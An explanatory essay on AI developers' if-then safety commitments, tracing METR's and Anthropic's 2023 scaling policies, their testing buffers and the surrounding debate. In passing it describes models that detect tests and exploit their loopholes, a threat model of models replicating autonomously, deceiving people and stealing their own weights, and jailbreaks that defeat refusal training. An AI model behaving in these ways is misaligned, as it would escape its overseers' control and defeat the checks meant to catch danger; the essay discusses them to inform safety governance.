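# If-then safety commitments: promising safeguards or a pause when AI systems reach set capability levels

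## The demand for a full safety plan, and the conditional promise offered instead

In an if-then safety commitment, an AI developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards such a model would need, and promises to delay its work if a model gains the ability before the safeguards are ready. Companies began publishing these commitments in 2023. By then, critics were asking for more. They wanted companies to explain in full, in advance, how they intended to keep highly capable AI safe.

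The AI models at issue consist mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them, which determine how a model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a computer, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly over a vast body of text and other data until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. Deployment means putting the model to use by releasing it to the public, selling access to it, or using it inside the company that made it (internal deployment). A model can keep gaining abilities after the main training run. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science guided by over 100 experts, found that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting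 it use more computing power for each answer.

Because abilities emerge from training in this way, a developer learns what a new model can do largely by testing it, and nobody can say when a particular dangerous ability will appear. Bengio and colleagues judge that between 2026 and 2030 progress could plausibly slow or stall, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. Recent progress was fast. In about a year, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably finish went from those taking a human programmer under ten minutes to those taking about half an hour, though leading systems still failed at some tasks that look simple.

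Safeguards can take years to build, so a company that starts only when it discovers a dangerous ability has started too late. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, gives the example of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get round the refusals. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) saw no guarantee that anyone would solve this problem within any particular time. Even if someone did, the developer would also have to protect the model weights from theft, because anyone with a copy can undo the refusal training.

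### What the critics want, and why they want it first

The planning critique holds that developers should not build highly capable AI until they can explain in full how they will keep it safe. *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (Bensinger, 2022), posted in December 2022 on the online forum LessWrong, was an early public statement of this demand. Rob Bensinger wrote it up for two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. OpenAI had recently published its approach to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, and proposed using AI systems to help with the research. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach but praised OpenAI for stating it, and they challenged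 Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs.

Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had a plan, even a secret one. Soares guessed that people inside them had plans or parts of plans that the organisations had never agreed on. Bensinger had not shown the post to any of the three companies beforehand and acknowledged that it might be wrong about them.

On this view, a plan is useful even though nobody should expect events to follow it, because it forces a project to state its crucial assumptions in one place. People can then spot assumptions that contradict each other and trace what else has to change when new information overturns one. Under the challenge, a company could leave sensitive parts vague, and it could publish a branching plan if it expected to settle some important uncertainty later. It could not rely on the hope that things would go well because it would be especially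 conscientious once it had an AGI.

One commenter took up the exercise and identified assumptions on which OpenAI's approach seemed to rest. Learning by trial and error works only if failures give clear warning before they become fatal. Using each model to help align the next requires that the company can hold the next one back until the alignment work is ready, or that the current one will do no irreparable harm in the meantime. "What are the organizational procedures allowing this?" the commenter asked. OpenAI had also called research on robustness and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) important, yet no step of its approach appeared to depend on that research. The commenter compared this to a theorem with a stated assumption that its proof never uses, which is a reason to distrust the proof. The commenter recommended that OpenAI make its assumptions explicit, publish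 predictions that could show them to be false, and set up a system that checks the predictions and forces a change of course.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) judges a plan by its outcome. He wants "justifiable cause to believe" that a powerful AI will not kill literally everyone, and says he no longer cares what method provides it. This is about as low as a standard can be, since he would count any survivors as success, but it is hard to meet because the grounds for belief must exist before the system does. *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, a reply to the LessWrong challenge from January 2023, judged that OpenAI was far from having a realistic plan. It added that no other developer had one either, but that this was no comfort because "reality doesn't grade on a curve".

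One argument in these texts does not depend on catastrophe being likely. Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail, studying the failure and trying again, which works only if people survive the failures. If some failures of very capable AI would be irreversible, confidence in its safety has to come from reasoning done beforehand. A developer that cannot write that reasoning down gives outsiders no grounds to think it exists, so the developer should wait.

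The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has turned the demand into something like a checklist. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven researchers and governance experts graded nine AI companies, in part on whether they had published a credible strategy for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Such a strategy should contain:

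- a detailed technical agenda that is highly likely to solve alignment and control, with the means to detect a misaligned system, to keep it from escaping human control, and to respond to serious warning signs;
- clear criteria for halting development or deployment, and a roadmap to cyber-defences that can withstand terrorist groups and well-resourced states before critically dangerous systems exist;
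- an account of how the company, or society, would govern such a system, how to stop insiders from using it to seize political power, and how to distribute the benefits if AI causes mass unemployment.

The institute wants all this early because several of the companies predict AGI within two to five years, and it thinks their strategies should be as developed as their ambitions. No company came close to meeting this demand. In the index's existential safety domain, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. The panel found "no explicit safety strategy" even in the top three, which scored higher because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The institute also looked for numerical bounds on the risk that alignment or control would fail, and found none from Anthropic or OpenAI. The Independent reported in December 2025 that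 no company had scored above a D in the previous edition. David Krueger, a member of the 2026 panel, called the lack of progress towards credible plans "scandalous" in a comment the Future of Life Institute published with the grades.

The letter grades deserve some caution because they are based on public documents and a voluntary survey, which four of the nine companies did not return, and the institute concedes that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor strategy. The index also reflects the institute's own position, since one of its 37 indicators tracks whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human ability) until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. The finding behind the grades is harder to dispute, because any company could refute it by publishing a strategy.

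By late 2026 some critics wanted the plan to cover more. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, invited any AI company with a better plan to tell him about it. In *AI #197*, he considered a superintelligence that does what its makers want, and argued that strong forces would push people to hand the future over to it. If nobody can find a good plan even for that case, he wrote, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build superintelligence.

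### Whether useful work has to wait

Some people who take the danger just as seriously think "plan" is the wrong word. A plan suits an undertaking that fails by default, such as starting a company, which requires the founders to take several particular steps. Risk from AI may be different. Aligning the first systems of roughly human ability could turn out to be easy or extremely hard, and if there is a fair chance that it is easy, there is a fair chance of avoiding disaster even without a brilliant strategy. People who want to improve that chance need something more like a sports team's playbook, a set of moves that each help a little if they go fairly well and a lot if they go very well, regardless of how the others turn out.

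The usual version of this argument involves alignment research, standards and monitoring, better information security, and the success of at least one careful company among the leaders. For example, someone might draft a crude, voluntary standard under which no developer may deploy a model able to copy itself and survive on its own, unless the developer can give strong assurances about security and alignment. If a few leading companies signed, the holdouts would begin to look odd and lose some talent and customers. When governments decided to regulate, they would copy what was already working. The standard's defenders admit that companies would find ways to bend it, and that it might slow the cautious companies while careless ones overtake them, but they think it would still do more good than having no rule.

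The two sides disagree mainly about the odds. If failure is nearly certain by default, a collection of modest improvements will not prevent it, and only a worked-out route to success is of much use. If there is a real chance of success by default, waiting for a complete plan means forgoing improvements that are available now. Nobody has a way to measure these odds. The playbook argument is also a better guide to what a worried person should work on than to what entitles a company to go ahead. Its case for the careful company relies on the premise that others will build the technology anyway.

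### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same uncertainty when they consider whether to regulate, a predicament that Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

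Weapons advice illustrates both problems. Requiring every developer to guard its model weights against terrorists would burden many companies whose models could not help a terrorist. But if regulators waited for proof of danger, that proof might be an attack. Proponents of the planning critique consider the danger of waiting decisive, because a government can repeal a bad rule but cannot undo a catastrophe. Their argument is strong when the feared harm is irreversible, but weaker for the many serious harms that are recoverable.

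Testing models before release, which should ease the dilemma by producing evidence sooner, has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before deployment.

### The bare form of the commitment

An if-then commitment tries to avoid this dilemma by having the developer decide now what it will do if evidence shows that a model has a given capability. Karnofsky's formula is that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs the time. His example is a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer of such a model must ensure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it. As long as no model has the ability, the commitment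 requires little more than testing. Much of its appeal is that someone who expects such a model next year and someone who expects never to see one can both sign it.

The detailed version of the example has three parts. The first is the capability threshold, which a model reaches if it could advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The second is the safeguards. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined person's attempts to get the advice, and may store the weights only where a terrorist would be very unlikely to obtain them. The third is that a developer who cannot meet these conditions must not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing further development once there are signs that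 the threshold is near.

If-then commitments depend on capability evaluations, tests that aim to show whether a model has reached a threshold or is close to it. The ideal test would give determined novices some basic equipment and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare their results with those of a group working without the model. Nobody can run this test, because success would produce a real weapon. Researchers can instead use laboratory tasks that pose similar difficulties with a harmless pathogen, though these are slow and expensive. They can also record novices consulting a human expert, then check whether a model answers the same questions as well as the expert did. The cheapest method, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

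A model that cannot answer the questions in an easy test of this last kind is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, so a poor score helps to rule out the danger, provided that the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance. A good score is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, because it may have memorised similar questions, and because answering questions is easier than guiding an amateur through months of laboratory work. Developers can allow for this with a safety buffer. They set the warning threshold at some level below the one they think dangerous, and bring in the safeguards when a model reaches it.

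A commitment of this form is arguably part of a plan. The Future of Life Institute's own list includes criteria for halting, and the LessWrong challenge expressly allowed for branches. Yet the commitment states what the safeguards must achieve without explaining how anyone will achieve it. If jailbreaks remain unsolved when a model crosses the threshold, only the promise to stop is left, and the company must honour it when it has the most to lose by stopping. It is unclear whether a promise about such future decisions is a plan or a way of delaying one.

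## 2023: the first policies tie further scaling to measured capabilities

The first formal policies of this kind appeared in September 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on the 19th, and on the 26th ARC Evals, a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, published a general account of what such a policy should contain. The team was part of the non-profit Alignment Research Center until December 2023, when it became independent and took its present name, METR. Although Anthropic published first, it credited METR with originating the idea, and METR helped write Anthropic's text, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*.

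### METR's outline of a good policy

In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR defined such a policy as a statement of two things: the level of AI capability that a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to go on deploying models or scaling them up until those measures improve. Scaling here means more than larger training runs. METR also counted better tools, better prompting and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of data), since these make a model more capable too. A good policy would have five components:

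- **Limits:** the observations about dangerous capabilities that would show that further scaling is unsafe, or may well be.
- **Protections:** the parts of the developer's current protective measures that are necessary to contain catastrophic risks.
- **Evaluation:** the procedures for catching early warning signs promptly.
- **Response:** the developer's readiness to pause further improvements, and to treat a dangerous model with enough caution, if capabilities pass the limits and protections cannot improve quickly.
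- **Accountability:** the means by which the developer makes sure that it carries out its commitments, lets others check and criticise them, and avoids changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

Limits are the "if" in the basic commitment, and protections are the "then". A developer uses evaluation to find out whether the "if" has come true. Accountability is an additional element that relates to doubts about whether a company will keep its word.

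Like Karnofsky after it, METR expected such conditional promises to appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry. It added that the evaluations must be sufficiently accurate, and most of the difficulty is in meeting that condition. Two people can agree to the same promise and still disagree about which test result would show that the danger is real, or how strong the safeguards should then be. They would have to settle this before anyone could apply the policy.

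METR illustrated the idea with two capabilities, one of which is help with biological weapons. It proposed two safeguards, blocking the help and protecting the model's weights. A developer that cannot block the help must not deploy the model, even internally. A developer that cannot protect the weights must secure them as well as it can and build no further models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. Karnofsky used the same example and safeguards a year later, but his version was stricter because he would not let the developer keep the model at all.

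The other capability is "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model's ability to acquire resources, make copies of itself and cope with new obstacles in the outside world. Criminals or hostile states could use such a model as an unusually flexible computer worm that spreads by deceiving people as well as by exploiting software faults. METR thought such a system might grow to millions of copies, and might be impractical to shut down if even a few people helped it. As protection, METR proposed very good information security to stop the weights from leaving the company through theft or the model's own actions. In the longer run, developers might also need assurance that the model is aligned. A developer that lacked these protections when the ability emerged would confine the model to extremely secure settings, pause further development, or both.

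METR thought that if a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so hasten that danger, adequate protection might depend on major advances in basic science, which could take a long and unpredictable time. A developer might then commit to an indefinite pause. Critics most want a plan for these capabilities, for which METR offered a pause but no safeguards.

METR acknowledged that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new, and that it could not be sure anyone would build tests that reliably catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. It also worried that people would misunderstand how much a policy must contain to prevent the risk. In October 2023 it edited the proposal after some readers feared that the text would seem to offer such policies as a substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause if the world could agree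 on one. In the edited version, METR states that it expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It recommends them because companies can adopt them quickly, and because regulators could later draw on tested practices and on people who know how to carry them out.

### The escape clause

METR also saw that its proposal might increase the risk if it slowed cautious developers while incautious ones rushed ahead. It therefore suggested that developers include an escape clause in their policies. A developer could invoke the clause if it believed that other companies' continued scaling posed unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted every other way of preventing them, including intensive campaigning for regulation. In some scenarios, the developer might then continue scaling while working with governments on immediate limits that would bind all developers, including itself.

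In exchange, the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would have to make clear that AI systems, including its own, already posed catastrophic risks, and it would be accountable for the decision to continue scaling.

The clause gives a company a way out that it would be reluctant to use. A chief executive who tells a government that the company's own product may cause a catastrophe invites the regulation the company has been asked to campaign for, and probably alarms investors and staff. But the company itself judges whether the risk from its rivals is unacceptable and whether it has tried everything else, and METR did not list the public among those the company must tell. A company could also avoid the embarrassment by rewriting its policy before the clause applied. The accountability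 component is meant to make that harder, but under a voluntary policy nobody outside the company can forbid it.

### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic (2023) limited its policy to catastrophic risks. It defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It expected such harm to come either from people misusing a model or from a model acting autonomously against its makers' intentions. It also separated the risks of using a model from the risks of possessing one, since someone could steal the model or it could escape. Deployment measures address the risks of use and determine when Anthropic may use or release a model, while containment measures address the risks of possession and determine when it may train one.

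Anthropic organized these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level adds to the requirements of the one below.

| Level | Dangerous capabilities | Containment measures | Deployment measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously none, as with a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None | None |
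| ASL-2, Anthropic's level in September 2023 | Early signs, such as information about bioweapons that is too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for ASL-3 warning signs | Existing good practice, such as refusal training, rules for users and channels for reporting faults |
| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than exists without language models, or low-level autonomous abilities | Security that groups without state backing are unlikely to defeat, and that states can defeat only at significant expense; tests for ASL-4 warning signs | Automated detection of misuse, maximum response times for jailbreaks, and intensive attempts by experts to extract dangerous help |
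| ASL-4 | Definition due before Anthropic trains an ASL-3 model | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

A model counts as ASL-3 if it already has the dangerous ability or would gain it through additional work costing less than 1% of its training. Refusal training does not affect the classification, because someone who stole the model could almost certainly remove its refusals for less than that. The comparison with existing risk excludes other companies' language models. Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from rivals' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one.

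Refusals and other safeguards matter again at deployment. Anthropic promised not to release an ASL-3 model until world-class experts had spent many dozens of hours on each subject trying and failing to get seriously dangerous help from it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that this would "require research breakthroughs", but Anthropic expected the requirement to become relevant within a year or two.

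Anthropic regarded this pressure as an advantage. A pause would give it a reason to solve the safety problem, because it could not scale further until it did. In the meantime, it could use its strongest permitted models to help. Amodei described teams in security and other areas that had to hire quickly to have ASL-3 measures ready in time for ASL-3 models. By May 2024, about 8% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or something close to it, according to its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). So the commitment led to preparation before any model reached the threshold, at least for dangers that Anthropic had already defined.

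### Why the higher levels were blank

Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels undefined. Biosafety rules can list the organisms that belong at the highest level because those organisms exist, but the higher ASLs covered AI systems that nobody had built. Anthropic judged that definitions written in 2023 "would almost certainly not stand the test of time" and admitted that its approach had an unavoidable element of "building the airplane while flying it". It made what it called iterative commitments, promising to define each new level before it first trained a model at the level below, starting with ASL-4 before its first ASL-3 model.

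This is a promise to write the plan in instalments, each before the company needs it. How well it answers the planning critique depends on whether each instalment arrives early enough to act on, and Anthropic's own guess about ASL-4 gives some reason for doubt. Anthropic expected to need security that would make theft prohibitively costly even for a state helped by many employees and by the model itself, which would probably require new research and several years of planning. It also expected to need an "affirmative case", drawing on progress in interpretability and alignment, that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures. It published the guess so that preparations could begin, but it was only bound to define ASL-4 by the time ASL-3 arrived. If ASL-4 models followed within a year or two, a definition written that late would leave too little time to build the safeguards,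 and Anthropic would have to pause until the research was done.

It was also somewhat unclear what the instalment had to contain. In the policy, the commitment covered the dangerous capabilities and the tests for their warning signs. In the announcement, Anthropic said it would also write the ASL-4 safety measures by then, which is a larger undertaking. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped the commitment to define the next level because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels.

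### What happens when a model reaches the warning line

In version 1.0, Anthropic set out what it would do if a test showed that a model was approaching the next level. If the containment measures for that level were already in place, it would activate them and carry on training. Otherwise it would pause training and analyse the model, and what it did next would depend on the findings:

- **The test was too cautious and the model is not close to the next level.** Anthropic builds new tests, updates the policy through its formal process and resumes training.
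- **The model is close to the next level.** Training stays paused until Anthropic has defined that level and implemented its containment measures.
- **The model has already passed the next level during training.** Anthropic locks down access to the weights at once, and senior staff, including the chief executive, consider whether the danger is great enough to delete them. A detailed review and a change to the policy follow.
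- **A model already in use turns out to be more capable than the tests showed.** Anthropic stops offering it to new customers and checks existing uses for serious risks. In an emergency it adds the minimum safeguards that would let it keep serving existing customers responsibly.

The first finding depends most on the company's honesty, because Anthropic's own staff would decide whether the test that had put an expensive training run on hold was too strict. Anthropic did limit its freedom, though it gave outsiders no veto. Changing the policy required the approval of its board, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic would also include every change in the published policy before it took effect.

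Anthropic pledged to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause in training or a long delay before releasing a model. Customers would keep access to models that had already passed their tests, so the company could keep earning money. This made the promise to pause more believable, although Anthropic did not say how long or how costly a pause it could afford. When the British government asked for its views on such policies in 2023, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its own policy, and stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

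The only escape clause in Anthropic's policy was narrower than METR's. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help in the defence. It would do so only in consultation with governments and would make its case public as far as possible. Ordinary competition from other AI companies did not qualify. By 2026 Anthropic had given up this position, and it now says it cannot commit to following its recommendations for the whole industry unilaterally.

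### How much room the safety buffer left

A developer might overshoot a threshold without noticing, because training can carry a model past it between tests and thorough tests take time. Anthropic tried to prevent this with a testing schedule and a safety buffer. It would test for the next level's capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training, plus the extra calculation that a developer would have needed to get the same result without better training techniques. The tests were meant to give warning when a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level.

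If the dangerous level is T, the warning line is T/6, or about 0.17T. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just before it reaches that line and finds nothing. The next test falls due when effective compute has grown fourfold, at 4 × T/6, or about 0.67T. That test gives the warning, and the model would need another 1.5x to reach T. A model that was further below the line at its last uneventful test is tested sooner after crossing it, and the remaining margin can be as large as 6x.

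The margin has to cover the time the tests take, because Anthropic meant to keep training during the tests. Compute accumulates at a steady rate on a fixed set of machines, so a run that took 60 days to reach 0.67T would reach T in another 30.

The worst-case margin is the buffer divided by the interval, here 6/4. Tests that understate a model's ability reduce this margin. If they make every model look as if it had been trained with half its actual effective compute, a model could reach 0.33T before the tests showed it at the warning line. The next test might then come only at 1.33T, when the model is already dangerous. The table gives the worst case for several combinations.

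| Interval between tests | Tests understate effective compute by | Highest level without a warning | Latest next test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | Nothing | 0.17T | 0.67T | 1.5x to spare |
| 4x | 1.5x | 0.25T | T | Nothing to spare |
| 4x | 2x | 0.33T | 1.33T | Overshoot |
| 4x | 5x | 0.83T | 3.33T | Overshoot |
| 8x | Nothing | 0.17T | 1.33T | Overshoot |
| 2x | Nothing | 0.17T | 0.33T | 3x to spare |

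If the test points fall at random relative to the warning line on a logarithmic scale, tests that understate ability by 2x would let a model past T about one time in five, and tests that understate it by 5x would do so nearly nine times in ten.

The row with an 8x interval shows why the schedule mattered as much as the tests. Amodei told the summit that the compute available for AI was growing by 8x a year, so a developer that tested its largest model only once a year could pass the threshold between tests even if the tests were perfect. OpenAI published a trial version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. The framework rated models from low to critical in areas such as cybersecurity, and allowed further development only of those that scored "high" or below with safeguards in place. OpenAI also chose a shorter testing interval, promising to test at every 2x increase in effective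 compute during training, according to the passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. With a buffer the size of Anthropic's, that would double the worst-case margin to 3x.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives a sense of how large the error in the tests might be. The paper collects published techniques for improving a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use tools or prompting it to reason step by step, and estimates how much more training compute would have produced the same gain. On tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, one small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat a model trained with about 20 times as much compute. Most of the techniques gave gains equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, and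 some to more than 20 times, while fine-tuning for them typically cost under 1% as much as the original training.

If testers missed one technique worth 5x, their error could therefore be several times larger than a 1.5x margin. The comparison is rough, because Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' results and had little confidence in any single estimate. Each gain also applied mainly to particular tasks, whereas more training tends to improve a model on most tasks. Anthropic had also promised to test its models with the best techniques it knew, so only techniques that it had overlooked, or that nobody had yet invented, would count as error. Davidson and colleagues recommended considering a safety buffer to allow for such techniques.

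This arithmetic depends on knowing where T is. For autonomous abilities, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, such as building a simple computer worm on a closed test network. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks would trigger the warning. Anthropic chose one half as a cautious figure to provide the buffer, but gave no calculation showing that a model that passes half the tasks is six times below the dangerous level. It had not yet published any tests for misuse.

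After eight months of practice, Anthropic wrote that no one could guarantee that testing brings out all of a model's relevant abilities. It accepted that warning thresholds might be crude or arbitrary, but still saw value in setting them in advance to guard against commercial pressure to relax them. In October 2024 it dropped the 6x figure, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer it needed. It also moved the regular tests from every three months to every six, because the shorter schedule had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. Other developers kept a buffer without fixing its size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework only 25% for explaining how it allows for improvements after training, although the company had reserved the right to adjust its warning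 threshold if progress made its "safety buffer" inadequate.

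## Late 2023: does a conditional promise answer the demand for a plan?

In the weeks after Anthropic published its policy, people argued about conditional promises on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a related discussion site. Almost everyone thought that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and some on both sides would have halted its development worldwide if they could. They disagreed about whether a promise to stop later, under stated conditions, made a disaster less likely or only made continued scaling look responsible. Some of the fullest defences came from people with a stake in the answer. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had helped draft the policy, and another advocate was married to the company's president. Both disclosed these connections.

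### A pause with its end written in

Earlier in 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Hubinger objected that such calls gave companies and governments nothing definite to adopt. Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop presumably has some idea of what would justify ending it. A company can write that condition into a responsible scaling policy as a stated target for safety, alignment or security.

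Hubinger also thought a promise to pause later was politically easier to obtain than an immediate pause. A company that pauses today gives up income within its reach, while one that promises to pause at some future threshold gives up income it may never see. Once most companies have signed, governments need to make a reckless minority follow the rest, which they are good at. But a company that reaches the threshold must then give up income within its reach to keep its promise.

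He sketched how this might end well. While models are weak, developers mostly need tests showing that a model could not do serious damage even if it tried. Governments base laws on the companies' policies, and researchers learn to read a model's inner workings well enough to tell whether it is deceiving its makers. Regulators then require that understanding before companies scale past any model that might be able to seize control. If the research fails, the law stops the companies from scaling further, and they have to move people and money from scaling into interpretability.

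Nobody knew in 2023 what such a test of understanding would consist of. Hubinger wanted companies to admit this by leaving "an explicitly empty hole" in their policies where the test should be. Critics objected that his sketch assumed a solution to the hardest problem. Supporters answered that every account of success currently has to assume one, and invited the critics to produce an account that did not. This is a fair answer for a research programme, which may aim at something nobody has done before, but it is a weaker reason to let a company keep scaling, because a company with no route to safety can pause instead.

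One critic, replying to Hubinger in defence of the open letter, rejected the presumption that a pause is temporary. The critic argued that nobody may ever find a way to mitigate the risks of the next generation of systems, and that a company that pauses until it believes things are safe faces the same competitive pressure that drives scaling now. The critic wanted developers to satisfy outside organisations that scaling was safe before they resumed. Hubinger's position was similar. He wanted governments to make the conditions mandatory, and thought the most likely way to get a full stop was to set thresholds that nobody could meet.

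Other critics worried that governments would in the meantime model laws on the policies. Under such laws, they argued, a company might be free to scale until an auditor showed that its models were dangerous and its safeguards inadequate, whereas in other high-risk industries the operator has to show that its product is safe. A supporter of the policies agreed that the burden of proof belonged on the developer, but thought this could be difficult because the evidence that larger models are safe might come only from building them.

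### Supporters who would rather have paused the world

Two other advocates defended the policies as a second-best measure. One, who had been refining the idea, thought a lasting, enforced global pause that included a halt to making some computing hardware would reduce the risk further, but he doubted that governments would agree to it. He thought a pause on large training runs in the West alone might even do harm. Chips would keep accumulating, so development would leap ahead when it resumed, and some of the work would move to countries with laxer rules. One commenter objected that AI Impacts, a research group, had looked for historical cases of such a hardware-driven leap and found none.

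This advocate thought even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's reduced risk somewhat, because it created urgency about missing safeguards and gave outsiders a text to criticise. He did not see it as a substitute for regulation, and said he would have had significant reservations if he had thought it made regulation harder to pass.

The other advocate, who is married to Anthropic's president, put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on the existing course. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. He was less sure about partial pauses, because a temporary ban on large training runs that left chip production and algorithmic research alone could be followed by faster progress than before the ban. Responsible scaling policies attracted him partly because they had broad appeal. He stressed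 that people could agree that certain test results would justify stopping, even if they thought there were other grounds for stopping too.

The same advocate conceded a good deal to the planning critique. He saw more than a one-in-ten chance that AI would transform society within a few years, and thought that in that case nobody could realistically have adequate safeguards ready. He did not expect safeguards to be in place when AI reached the threshold, but he backed conditional promises as a way of getting people used to the idea of stopping.

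### Would the listed duties stop anyone?

Several commenters doubted that Anthropic had committed to anything that would slow it down. To train an ASL-3 model, the company mainly had to put a list of security measures in place, and one critic pointed out that it could do so whenever it chose. He could not imagine Anthropic wanting to keep scaling and being unable to. Another critic thought the commitment to define ASL-4 was no stronger, since Anthropic could meet it by publishing a document with any content.

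Defenders replied that the order of events mattered, because Anthropic would have to wait if the security was not ready in time. One of them granted that this was a relatively weak commitment to stop scaling and that much depended on the ASL-4 definition still to come. Participants set up an online prediction market on whether Anthropic would pause for at least a month, and the probability at one point was 35%. That was high enough to make one critic think somewhat better of the security commitment.

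Another supporter added that a company which prepares early enough never needs to pause. That is right, but it means that the absence of pauses doesn't show whether a promise is working or requires too little. To find out, one has to check whether the listed measures match the danger. Anthropic acknowledged that its ASL-3 security left a gap, since a state could still steal the model at significant expense.

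### How much risk is acceptable?

Siméon Campos, who had been working on AI standards in European and international bodies, thought that nobody could judge whether the measures were adequate, because the companies had never stated how much risk they would accept. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), he compared METR's outline with ISO 31000, a general international standard for managing risk. Under the usual method, an organisation first decides how likely and how severe a harm it will tolerate. It then searches systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk, and reduces the risks until they fall within the limit. Tests of a model's abilities are most useful later, for checking that the estimates still hold. Campos complained that METR and Anthropic were using these tests in place of the estimates.

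Campos took nuclear power as his model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires that a reactor design suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive in the outside world or steal its own weights. Campos argued that for a catastrophe, it matters a great deal whether "unlikely" means one in ten or one in a thousand. He also argued that if the event happened, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky. In one sample threshold from METR, a model let most people with a life-science degree match specialists at developing bioweapons. Campos asked why the threshold should be most of them, and whether 10% would be acceptable.

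He had asked some forecasters and safety researchers for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and reported answers above 1% and as high as 5%. They were people around him, not a representative sample, so the figures are better evidence of how worried his circle was than of the risk. He proposed that an independent panel estimate the risk properly, including, for example, how likely particular states were to steal such a model, and publish its methods and results.

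One objection is that nobody can credibly estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Campos answered that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also faced rare and poorly understood accidents, and learned to estimate their probability by trying. The comparison makes AI risk look easier to estimate than it is, because engineers could at least analyse how a reactor works, and Campos himself stressed that nobody understands language models that well. Still, outsiders can challenge a shaky number more easily than the word "unlikely".

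He criticized METR's escape clause most harshly, calling it the "white knight clause", because every company believes it is one of the good ones. The duty to inform state authorities did not reassure him, because he thought a state so inattentive that it needed a company to rescue it would hardly deter that company. He was glad that Anthropic had included only a weakened version of the clause.

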